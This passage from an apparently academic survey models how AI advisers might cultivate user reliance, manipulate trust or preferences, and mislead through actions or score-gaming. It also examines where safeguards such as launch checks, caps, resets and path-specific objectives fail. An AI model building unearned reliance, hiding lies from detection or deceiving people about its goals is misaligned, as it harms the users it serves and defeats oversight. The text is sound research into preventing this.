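where $q(m)$ is the approval for the content of the message and $\alpha$ is the extra approval per unit of reliance.

### The patience threshold

Cultivating is an investment. It costs $c$ now and adds $\eta(1-\varepsilon)$ to reliance from the next round on. In each later round the adviser earns $\alpha$ for every unit of the addition that remains, and the remainder shrinks by a factor of $1-\delta$ per round. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the total return is

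$$\alpha\eta(1-\varepsilon)\big[\gamma+\gamma^2(1-\delta)+\gamma^3(1-\delta)^2+\dots\big]=\frac{\alpha\eta(1-\varepsilon)\,\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

The return is highest when the person doesn't yet rely on the adviser at all. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ and the return equal to $c$ gives the discount factor at which the first cultivating message just pays for itself:

$$\gamma^*=\frac{c}{\alpha\eta+c(1-\delta)}.$$

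Oberman proves that an adviser at or below this threshold does best by always answering. If reliance doesn't fade, an adviser above the threshold does best by cultivating from the start, stopping once the losses from cultivating exceed the gains, and answering from then on.

In the paper's main example, $\alpha=1$, $c=0.1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\delta=0$, so the threshold is $0.1/0.11$, or about 0.909. With a discount factor of 0.95, the adviser loses 0.1 and gains 0.19 from the first cultivating message. The gain shrinks as reliance grows, and it falls below the loss when reliance reaches about 0.47, after 64 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the adviser would continue until reliance reached about 0.90. Stopping doesn't help the person much, because without fading their reliance stays where it is.

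If reliance resets to zero at the end of each session, the adviser has less time to make up for what it gives up by cultivating reliance. In a session of $\tau$ rounds, the first message affects only the $\tau-1$ rounds after it, so its return is $0.19\,(1-0.95^{\tau-1})$. This is 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is too low for the adviser to cultivate at all, and 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is just high enough. In the 16-round session, the adviser uses only the first message to cultivate, and reliance rises to 1 percent. In a 50-round session, it would cultivate for the first 27 rounds and bring reliance to 24 percent.

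Fading has a large effect on these numbers. If 5 percent of reliance faded each round, the threshold discount factor would rise to 0.952, and an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 would never cultivate reliance, however long the relationship. At 10 percent, cultivation would not benefit the adviser at any discount factor below 1. Where cultivation is still worthwhile, the adviser may have to continue it to replace the reliance that fades. Oberman computed a case with $\eta=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$ in which the adviser never stops cultivating, and reliance settles at two thirds.

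The same reward can thus produce an honest adviser in one deployment and one that cultivates reliance in another. Oberman concludes that safety evaluations should examine memory and the length of the relationship as well as the system's tendencies. For a trained chatbot, the relevant horizon is the period over which training counted rewards, which may differ from how long people use the chatbot.

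### Launch checks, caps and resets

To study safeguards, Oberman measures a person's control by the average value their own choices can still secure if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. In the example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and without advice would always choose the hard one. With reliance at $\varepsilon$, they can secure only $1-\varepsilon$ per round. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person loses nothing in practice, but their control is still reduced because they couldn't fully resist if the advice changed.

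One safeguard is to measure reliance before launch and require that no message shift the person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Every message passes this test, because the person acts on their own with probability $1-\varepsilon$ whatever the adviser says. In the example, reliance can start at zero and rise to 0.47 or 0.90 without any message failing it. Oberman proves that no limit calculated from reliance at launch alone, without regard to the adviser's horizon, can rule out an almost total loss of control. The proof doesn't cover a regulator who measures reliance repeatedly, rather than once, and steps in when it rises.

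A cap on reliance does better if the interaction cannot change it. Suppose the person's reward in each round lies between 0 and 1. With a cap of $\bar\varepsilon$, the value that the adviser can put at risk through its current influence is at most

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

out of a possible total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a cap of 2 percent, this is 8 out of 20. At 5 percent the bound reaches 20 and says nothing, although the actual loss in the example would be only 1. The adviser also still has an incentive to cultivate reliance up to the cap. It is unclear how anyone would enforce such a cap on a person's habits, and Oberman notes that the people in charge of it would be users of AI too.

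Memory resets change the adviser's incentive instead. In the example, if resets return reliance to zero every 15 rounds, the adviser has no reason to cultivate it. But resets do not limit reliance within a session, and a person who starts each session already trusting the adviser remains exposed.

A reset in practice also differs from the one in the model, because deleting a chatbot's memory may leave the user's habits unchanged. If reliance carries over and the adviser's objective counts later sessions, the adviser can still gain enough in those sessions to make up for what it gave up to cultivate reliance. *Brainrot* (2026) proposes measures that act more directly on the user's habits, including enforced time quotas and an assistant that suggests a break when it detects overreliance.

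None of these safeguards undoes harm that has already happened. Suppose a person is in a situation worth 1 per round, and the adviser keeps recommending an irreversible move to one worth 0. Even if a cap holds reliance at 5 percent, the person has a 92 percent chance of making the move within 50 rounds. Resets only slow this down, since each session in which the adviser rebuilds some reliance gives it another chance.

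### What the model assumes about people

Oberman assumes that people who don't follow the advice also don't use what it says, but real people often do. A driver may infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who can use the advice this way can secure at least as much as someone who ignores it, so the model overstates their loss of control. Oberman leaves open whether their control still falls steadily as reliance grows. But an adviser can also steer a person who always does the opposite of what it says, even though the model would put that person's reliance at zero.

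The model also holds the person's unaided skill fixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that systems built to give immediate help may weaken people's long-term abilities. In the model of *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people rely on an AI according to how well it performs, which changes how much they practise. Even an AI with no incentive to manipulate them can improve their performance at first and leave them worse off in the long run than if they had never used it. A reset would not restore lost skill. In the disuse model, loss of skill also makes the person's own choices worse, so their reliance becomes more valuable to an adviser that shares their goal.

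In other models, reliance depends on experience. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. They learn the true quality of an answer only by checking, and otherwise tend to judge it too favourably. When they could see others accepting answers unchecked, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other people's checking visible reversed the effect. Biswas's AI doesn't choose its messages strategically, but an adviser that did could build reliance in such a population by discouraging checking.

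The answer-or-cultivate result depends on the assumption that approval rises with reliance. Without that rise ($\alpha = 0$), the threshold is 1 and the adviser never cultivates. The evidence for the assumption is thin. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people reported growing dependence on AI over more than a year, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. These were attitudes to AI in general, not ratings of particular answers, but the finding doesn't suggest that people approve more of what they depend on. The assumption isn't needed for an adviser rewarded for continued use, because reliance would raise its reward directly.

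The cost $c$ matters just as much. Oberman assumes that a flattering message earns less approval than a helpful one. If it earns the same or more, the threshold disappears, and even an adviser with a very short horizon has no incentive to avoid flattery, so limiting session length would not solve the problem.

### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Oberman's threshold requires numbers for costs, returns and fading. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test that needs only the causal structure. Their causal influence diagrams show a system's decision, the quantities that make up its reward, and the other relevant variables, with arrows for direct causal effects. For the scouting robot, two paths matter:

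$$\text{advice}\to\text{choice of armour}\to\text{reward now}$$

$$\text{advice}\to\text{trust}\to\text{later compliance}\to\text{later reward}$$

A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could change its expected reward by changing that variable alone. To state this exactly, let $\mathcal U$ be the total reward and let $X_d$ be the value that a variable $X$ would have taken under decision $d$. There is an incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some decision $d$ gives

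$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid\text{observations}\big]\neq\mathbb E\big[\mathcal U\mid\text{observations}\big].$$

On the left, $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$, while the decision otherwise has its usual effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision to the reward through $X$. In the scout's diagram, trust and later compliance each lie on such a path.

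This incentive is broader than a manipulation incentive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the adviser in Oberman's example never cultivates, because it would gain 0.09 from the first cultivating message and lose 0.1. It still has a control incentive over reliance, since it would gain 0.09 if the extra reliance came without that loss. An adviser that earns trust by giving good advice has the same kind of incentive.

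The path test also doesn't show whether the adviser has an incentive to raise trust or to lower it. The diagram is the same whether distrustful people ignore the robot scout or do the opposite of what it advises, but the robot gains from raising trust in the first case and can gain from lowering it in the second. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives. The theorem covers a single decision, so analysing a series of decisions requires fixing a policy for the later ones.

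The diagram is most useful for ruling out incentives. At the last building of a mission, the robot's advice may still change the person's trust, but the diagram has no path from trust to any later reward. The robot therefore has no control incentive over trust unless the designer adds one, for example by giving it a bonus for being trusted.

Designers can also remove a path by changing the reward. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and may gain by making users' opinions more predictable. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then earns nothing, but showing content the user already likes still earns reward. The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user, or the recommender will again have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

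### Planning without a reward for changing trust

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this redesign. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political views are an example. The designer stops the system from earning any reward by changing those views, and so doesn't need to specify which views are right.

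Let $Z$ be the delicate variable, here trust, and let $\bar a$ be some default action. A planner with a path-specific objective evaluates a recommendation $a$ by

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big],$$

the reward it would expect if it recommended $a$ but trust developed as it would have under $\bar a$. The recommendation still gets credit for its effect on the person's choice now. It gets none for making the person easier to influence later.

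When this objective is applied to reliance in Oberman's example, with answering as the default, a cultivating message reduces the adviser's reward by 0.1 and brings no gain. The adviser therefore always answers, whatever its discount factor or the length of the session. The objective would not help if flattery immediately won better ratings, because that reward doesn't come from a change in reliance.

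The path-specific planner still responds to changes in the delicate variable that it didn't cause. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary planner pushes the person in, while the path-specific planner takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the same planner takes the short path.

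This feature leaves part of the scout's problem unsolved. With defiant people, the robot would no longer gain by lowering trust for later buildings, so it would give honest advice whenever trust was above 0.5. Below 0.5, it would still invert its advice because it gains from doing so at the current building, and trust would keep falling as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They also simulated a recommender that didn't meet this requirement, because its users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

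The choice of default for the delicate variable matters too. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how it would develop under a trusted policy, using a simpler rule for its natural development, or holding it at its current value. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific objective, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. An adviser that can't observe trust can't compute the objective, but a designer can in a simulation where the level of trust is known. In practice, the remedy, like the original planner, depends on a roughly correct model of how trust changes.

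The objective also removes useful reasons to build trust. Suppose an explanation takes 5 seconds and would raise a sceptical person's compliance from 30 to 60 percent at ten later buildings, where following the advice saves 2 seconds each time. The explanation would save 6 seconds on average, more than it takes to give. A path-specific planner would still skip it, because the whole benefit comes through trust. The table-clearing robot would no longer have a reason to drop bottles on purpose, but it would also have no reason to start with bottles so that people could learn that it was reliable.

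Farquhar and colleagues treat only some things about a user as delicate. In their recommender, changing users' preferences is off limits, but building loyalty through good service is fine. A designer who treats trust like loyalty keeps the useful explanation, but also the incentive to cultivate reliance. The designer can't settle this choice from the diagram, because both kinds of influence follow the same path. One option is to treat only unearned trust as delicate, but this requires a model of how much trust the evidence supports.

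Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive to manipulate and hiding it from the system. Restricting what an adviser can do, or penalising influence heavily, can remove the incentive. Path-specific objectives hide it, because the planner optimises as if its advice could not affect trust, even though it can.

### When advice changes what people want

Oberman's model holds the person's goals fixed, but an adviser can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences, beliefs or emotions may change as they use a system. In one of its examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health, so that she is satisfied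 with the diet she had asked it to prevent.

The model is an MDP in which the person's state of mind, $\theta$, determines how they judge each action. Including $\theta$ in the state lets the planner predict how the person will change, but designers still have to choose which of the person's judgements should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that choice.

Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates seeing them at −100, but after seeing them he becomes a believer and rates seeing more at +100. If the system counts his rating at each moment, its best strategy is to convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Converting him is best even when it plans a single step if it counts only his final view. Using his original preferences avoids this, but would keep him a believer if he already was one when the system first learned those preferences.

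Scoring outcomes by a person's original preferences doesn't always remove the incentive to change that person, either. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would come to hate the life. An adviser that scores every outcome by that ambition has an incentive to encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is. The adviser changes Derek's preferences as a side effect of pursuing his original ambition.

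Shortening the horizon has mixed effects. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a preference change is irreversible, influencing a person's preferences becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if the changed person would give higher ratings on average. In another example, clickbait raises a user's immediate reward but damages their trust in later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. A session limit short enough to stop an adviser from cultivating reliance could therefore encourage it to exploit people's trust, because the adviser would no longer take the later loss of trust into account.

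Path-specific objectives can score outcomes by a person's natural preferences, meaning those they would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues object that this gives up on helping people develop better than they would have without it, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The approach may also fail to prevent influence, since Derek's natural preferences still favour becoming a poet.

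Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a system to influence a person only if, in every state of mind they could reach, the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. A tutor might meet this standard if students approved of the lessons both before and after taking them. But the standard can rule out almost every action, because it blocks any action that the person would rate below doing nothing in even one of those states of mind. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

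## Advisers judged by their record

Most of the planners described so far assume that a person responds to advice by a fixed rule. Economists who study advice usually assume instead that people know an adviser may have its own goals and try to infer those goals from its advice and its record. Such people are harder to fool, but their suspicion can give even a well-meaning adviser a reason to mislead them.

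### Advice from someone with a different goal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on either side's payoff and that the receiver cannot check. A better-informed sender sends one message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from their own.

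Suppose the danger at a site is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The person wants a level of protection equal to the danger, the adviser wants 0.1 more than that, and each loses the square of the difference between the level chosen and the level they want. If the person took reports literally, the adviser would add 0.1 to every figure. The person would learn to correct for this and the adviser would exaggerate more, until the person could learn nothing about the danger from exact figures.

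A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for dangers above it. The person responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the adviser would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by saying "high" below 0.3 or "low" above it. Sobel and Crawford prove that in equilibrium the adviser always, in effect, reports only which interval contains the truth. In this example, a difference of 0.1 between the responses the adviser and the person want allows at most two intervals, and a difference of 0.01 allows seven. If the difference is 0.25 or more, the adviser can't convey anything.

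The person in this example isn't fooled, because 0.15 and 0.65 are the right responses on average. The vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to reporting the exact figure.

### Building credibility and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers people who don't know an adviser's motives and can judge it only by its actions. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are the opposite of the person's. It becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point an enemy may benefit from using that credibility to deceive the person.

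For example, suppose a person makes two decisions with help from the same adviser, each between a right and a wrong option. The first decision is worth 1 if they choose right and −1 if wrong, and the second is worth 3 or −3. A guess is worth 0 on average. The adviser is either a friend or an enemy, and an enemy gains whatever the person loses. The person thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the adviser is a friend, and finds out after each decision whether the advice was true.

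| Enemy's plan | First decision | Second decision | Total for the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | 1 | 0 (the person ignores it) | 1 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The enemy does better by telling the truth first. The person then follows its second recommendation, because there is still a 60 percent chance that the adviser is a friend. The true answer in the first round doesn't raise that figure, since a friend and an enemy would both have given it. A perfect record on small decisions is therefore no evidence of how this adviser will behave on a large one. If both decisions were worth 1, the enemy would get 1 by lying at once and 0 by waiting, so it would reveal itself immediately. Waiting is better for the enemy only if the second decision is worth more than twice as much as the first.

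An adviser that starts with less trust has to earn it. Suppose the person sees only a 30 percent chance that the adviser is a friend. If enemies always told the truth first, a true answer would leave that figure at 30 percent, and the person would ignore the second recommendation. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth first with probability 3/7 and otherwise lies. A true answer then raises the chance of a friend to

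$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac37}=0.5,$$

which is just enough for the person to follow the second recommendation some of the time (two times in three, if the enemy is to be indifferent between its two plans).

Once the person has caught an enemy lying, they ignore its advice rather than do the opposite. If they always did the opposite, the enemy would start telling the truth to mislead them. The defiant person in Guo and colleagues' simulation never takes this into account.

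### Good advisers who avoid looking bad

Sobel assumes that the friendly adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, lets that adviser choose whether to lie, and shows that an adviser with exactly the same goals as the person may lie to keep their trust.

One of Morris's examples is an investor whose financial adviser may be trying to sell off surplus stock. The asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and the investor chooses how much to buy, between 0 and 1. The best amount is 1 for a good asset and 0 for a bad one, and the investor's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and the best amount. A good adviser wants what the investor wants, while a bad adviser wants the investor to buy as much as possible whether the asset is good or bad. The bad adviser therefore isn't an enemy in Sobel's sense.

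Suppose the adviser's information is right 75 percent of the time, the investor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the adviser is good, and bad advisers always say "buy". By Morris's formulas, if the adviser says "buy" and is right, the investor's estimate of the chance that the adviser is good falls to 43 percent, because a bad adviser would have said the same. If the adviser says "buy" and is wrong, the estimate falls to 20 percent. An adviser who says "don't buy" proves that it is good, even if the advice is wrong.

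A good adviser with favourable information therefore faces a conflict. Saying "don't buy" raises the investor's expected loss on this decision from 0.22 to 0.44, but lowers it on the next from 0.206 to 0.188, because the investor will take the next recommendation more seriously. With these numbers, lying reduces the investor's overall expected loss only if the next decision matters at least about 12 times as much as this one.

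Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the adviser conveys no information in the first round. The more often good advisers say "don't buy", the more suspicious "buy" looks and the less the investor learns from "don't buy". A good adviser then does less harm by lying, because the investor is hardly listening, and in the end even bad advisers have no reason to say "buy". This loss of information is certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which is when it does the least harm.

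Judging advisers by their record can still be worthwhile, because it may lead bad advisers to give less biased advice and it helps the investor find out which kind of adviser they have. Morris shows that either benefit can be larger or smaller than the harm done when good advisers hold back, depending on the model's parameter values.

The result depends on what people suspect. If they fear an enemy with opposite interests, as in Sobel's model, accurate advice builds trust and a good adviser has no reason to lie. A good adviser also has less reason to lie if it values telling the truth for its own sake. An adviser that could later prove what it had seen could also be honest without hurting its reputation, and an AI adviser that logs its evidence might be able to provide that proof more easily than a human expert.

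### When nobody asks for advice

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, prove a harsher result for an adviser that faces a series of different people. Wolitzky's *Reputation in Markets* (2024) illustrates it with a car mechanic. Each driver's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the driver a payoff of $u$ and the wrong one gives $-w$, where $w > u$. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the driver, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later drivers see which repairs the mechanic did, but not whether the cars needed them.

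Suppose drivers would stop coming after 100 engine replacements in a row. A good mechanic who has done 99 and sees another car that needs an engine has a reason to do a tune-up instead, since this proves that they aren't the bad type. The wrong repair is worth it if the mechanic's discount factor is at least

$$\delta^*=\frac{u+w}{2u+w},$$

which is 0.75 when $u=1$ and $w=2$. But the driver can predict this and stays away. The mechanic's business then ends after 99 replacements, which creates the same temptation after 98, and so on back to the first driver. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even if the chance of a bad one was tiny to begin with. This version of the argument assumes that drivers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption the mechanic may get some work, but its value still shrinks to nothing as the mechanic becomes more patient.

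In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine identify two key conditions for this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and every action that would attract them must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad type. Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss when they all have long-run objectives. One person who uses the same adviser for years is closer to this case than a stream of strangers who see only its record.

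An adviser can build a reputation for frankness only if some people believe in that frankness from the start. In Wolitzky's version with $u=1$ and $w=2$, drivers always hire the mechanic if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the mechanic does the right repair regardless of reputation. When such honest mechanics and bad ones are both rare, the honest ones must be far more common than the bad ones to rescue the market. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a different kind of reputation, for doing what one has announced, and find that a patient player can use it to secure a high payoff when others are unsure which actions are currently possible.

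### Experts who avoid risky recommendations

A record can also distort advice when people doubt the adviser's ability rather than its motives. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Everyone sees whether the risky option succeeds if the client takes it, but if the client chooses the safe option, nobody learns whether the risk would have paid off, and the expert's reputation doesn't change.

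Let $G$ be what the expert gains in reputation from a visible success and $L$ what they lose from a visible failure. An expert who cares only about reputation recommends the risky option when its chance of success is above

$$\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The threshold is 50 percent for a little-known expert with $G=L=1$, and 80 percent for a famous one who gains only $G=0.5$ from another success but loses $L=2$ from a failure. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that the threshold rises with reputation if the ratio $L/G$ does. A client who would benefit from any risk with better than even odds therefore never hears from the famous expert about those with a 50 to 80 percent chance of success, and the expert's record looks excellent.

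Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) prove in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* that protecting an expert after a failure is a cheaper remedy than paying a bonus for success. Suppose an organisation wants to encourage recommendations with a 50 percent chance of success, and the projects that experts recommend succeed 70 percent of the time on average. For a project with a 50 percent chance, a payment after success and an equal payment after failure give the expert the same incentive to recommend it. But the organisation would pay the success bonus in 70 percent of cases and the failure payment in only 30 percent. The organisation can also protect experts without money, by judging each recommendation on whether it was defensible at the time.

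### A robot that misleads through its actions

People also infer a machine's motives from its actions. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a person who set a table together over two rounds. In each round, one of them can bring up to two plates. Both get 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, minus a penalty for effort. The penalty for bringing $n$ plates in a round is $0.2n^2$ for the robot and $0.25n^2$ for the person. The robot knows both penalties, but the person doesn't know the robot's.

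The robot's best plan depends on how it models the person. The table gives the results for a person who begins fairly sure that carrying plates has little downside for the robot.

| Robot's model of the person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: the person already knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic: the robot can make the person believe in any cost | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
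| Rational: the person knows that the robot may be pretending | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting: the person assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence them | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

Bringing a second plate adds 1 point and raises the effort from 1 times the robot's cost factor to 4 times. A robot that isn't pretending therefore stops at one plate only if that factor is above 1/3. A trusting person who sees one plate concludes that the factor is above 1/3, expects no more help and brings two plates. The robot's actual factor is 0.2, so it has misled them. The table ends up with three plates instead of four, and the person's reward is half what it would have been.

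A rational person knows that any robot with a factor above 1/7 would gain by pretending, so a single plate is weaker evidence to them. This protects them only if they already had reason to doubt the robot's act. When the person considers every factor between 0 and 1.5 equally likely, the single plate works on both types. The trusting person estimates the factor at 2/3 and the rational one at 4/7, both high enough to make them carry the plates.

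When the person trusts the robot, the robot's problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose state includes the person's belief about the robot. Losey and Sadigh solved such a problem in a simulation where a robot and a person push a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table away from the goal, which convinced the simulated person that its objective gave little weight to reaching the goal, and the person took over. This plan scored better on the robot's objective than the conservative and optimistic plans at every learning rate they tried.

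The trusting model also left the person better off. The simulated people initially estimated the robot's effort cost at about one fiftieth of its true value, and seeing the robot pull the table away moved their estimate in the right direction. When the simulated people didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table away was wasted effort, and the trusting model could do worse than the other two models.

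Losey and Sadigh then asked 10 volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot. In half the trials the robot always helped, and in the other half it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that the person would take over. People put in more effort with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the first robot and 3.45 for the second, even though this was one of the second robot's goals. Participants felt they understood both robots about equally well.

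The survey shows that the robot misled people about its goal, but it doesn't show that this made them work harder, since a falling pendulum needs more correction whatever they think of the robot. The researchers also used a simple rule based on their model of a trusting person instead of a computed plan. They see a use for such behaviour in rehabilitation, where robots that help too much can discourage patients from making an effort.

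### A public score that misses some lies

Many people judge an adviser by a score without seeing its full record. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones who describes each phone to a new buyer. The seller always describes good phones truthfully. When a phone is bad, the seller can either lie or admit it, and nobody buys a phone that the seller admits is bad. A public score between 0 and 1 rises a little after each admission and falls a little after each detected lie. Undetected lies leave it unchanged.

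The score overstates the seller's honesty because the undetected lies are missing from it. Suppose the seller lies about half of all bad phones and people detect 30 percent of the lies. Out of 100 bad phones, the seller admits to 50 and lies about 50, and 15 of those lies come to light. The record then contains 50 honest reports and 15 lies, so the score settles near 50/65, or 77 percent, although the seller is honest only half the time. In general, if the seller lies at rate $u$ and people detect a share $\gamma$ of the lies, the score settles at

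$$r^*=\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}.$$

Buyers who take the score at face value buy too often. If 30 percent of phones are good, a seller who lies about half the bad ones praises 65 phones in every 100. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main example, the share of buyers who accept praise equals the probability they assign to the phone being good. With a score of 77 percent, that probability is 65 percent, so the seller makes about 42 sales per 100 phones. A seller who always told the truth would make 30. A seller who lied about every bad phone would also make 30, because the score would fall to zero and only 30 percent of buyers would accept the praise.

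Now suppose that buyers know the detection rate and correct for it. They work out from the score that the seller lies half the time, so only 30 of the 65 praised phones are good. They buy 46 percent of the praised phones, which brings sales back to 30. The seller can praise more phones by lying more, but buyers discount the praise by just enough to cancel the gain. The seller's whole profit from managing the score therefore comes from lies that buyers fail to allow for. That profit also disappears if people detect every lie.

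In this example, correcting for undetected lies only makes the seller indifferent between honesty and lying. But if buyers mind missing a good phone more than buying a bad one, the seller does best by always lying, even when they read the score correctly. If they mind buying a bad phone more, the seller does best by always being honest.

Yu and colleagues' card-game robot had a similar incentive. When its reward included trust, it shifted its misleading advice towards cases where the player couldn't detect it.

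### Why build-and-exploit cycles usually fail

It might seem that the seller could do better by being honest until the score was high, lying until it was low, and then starting again. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that this gains nothing when the score adjusts slowly. Let $\bar\pi(r)$ be the rate of sales when the seller lies just often enough to hold the score at $r$, let $q(r)$ be the share of buyers who accept praise at that score, and let $b$ be the speed at which the score is rising. Sales at any moment are then

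$$\bar\pi(r)-\frac{q(r)}{1-(1-\gamma)r}\,b.$$

The fraction is the rate at which the seller trades sales for credibility. The seller gives up sales at this rate while the score rises and regains them at the same rate while it falls. Over a full cycle the two cancel, leaving an average of $\bar\pi$ over the scores along the way. In the example, $\bar\pi$ is 0.42 at a score of 0.77, but only 0.39 at 0.5 and 0.40 at 0.9, so the seller does best by staying at 0.77. In simulations where each recorded report moved the score 5 percent of the way to 0 or 1, a seller who lied above a single cutoff and told the truth below it came within 0.2 percent of the best possible policy.

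The cancellation requires a constant price and a seller who can switch between honesty and lying at no cost. When each switch cost 0.01 of a sale, simulated sellers did better by letting the score move through a range 0.05 wide, and higher costs favoured wider ranges. This result applies only to sellers who must be either fully honest or fully dishonest at any time, because a seller who lies at random about half of the bad phones never has to switch.

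Seasonal demand also makes cycles profitable, because a high score is worth more just before a busy season than just after it. The seller can build the score while demand rises and use it up at the peak. When demand swung 50 percent above and below its average, cycles raised sales by 5.4 percent for seasons of 200 phones, 1.3 percent for seasons of 400, and a negligible amount for seasons of 1,000.

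Sobel's enemy gains from building credibility and then using it to deceive largely because its game has an end and changing stakes, which the phone seller's does not. In the two-decision example, the enemy uses up all its credibility on the last decision and never has to rebuild it. The phone seller can also gain once by running down a high score. Starting from 0.95, it makes about 7 extra sales, but these don't change its average over an endless series of phones. The second decision in the example is also worth three times as much as the first, so the enemy has the same reason to wait as a seller before a busy season, whereas with equal stakes it would lie at once.

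The two models also differ in what people infer from a lie. In Sobel's model, the person is trying to find out whether the adviser is a friend, so one known lie ends the relationship. The phone buyers never conclude from a lie that the seller isn't a friend. A detected lie slightly lowers the seller's score, and a few honest reports restore it, so the seller can mix lies and honesty indefinitely.

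Reputation can move in cycles even without an ending or changing stakes, depending on how people learn about quality. Wolitzky describes a model in which occasional breakthroughs prove that a firm's product is good. The firm invests in quality while its reputation is low and stops once a breakthrough raises it, so its reputation keeps rising and falling.

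## How people treat advice they distrust

The models described so far differ in how people respond to an adviser they distrust. Phone buyers who see a low score buy less often, Sobel's receiver ignores a known enemy, and the simulated scout's defiant partner does the opposite of what the robot recommends. An adviser gains by inverting its advice when people defy it, so the case for expecting inverted advice depends on how often real people defy an adviser instead of ignoring it.

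### Reverse psychology between people

*Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) distinguishes two behaviours that people tend to confuse when they talk about reverse psychology: defiance, which is doing the opposite of what someone urges, and the tactic of asking for the opposite of what one wants. In the paper's example, a teacher uses the tactic by telling a bright student that he will always be in his sister's shadow, hoping that he will work harder. The student shows defiance if he studies to prove the teacher wrong.

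The best-known evidence on false requests, in which people ask for the opposite of what they want, is about how often people use them. MacDonald, Nail and Harper (2011) described several techniques of influence to 69 undergraduates and asked for examples from their own lives. Twenty-six gave a valid example of a false request, and 47 gave one of asking for too much and then settling for less. The median student estimated that they made a false request about once every six weeks. The study didn't measure how likely a distrustful person is to defy a recommendation, and a planner needs this probability.

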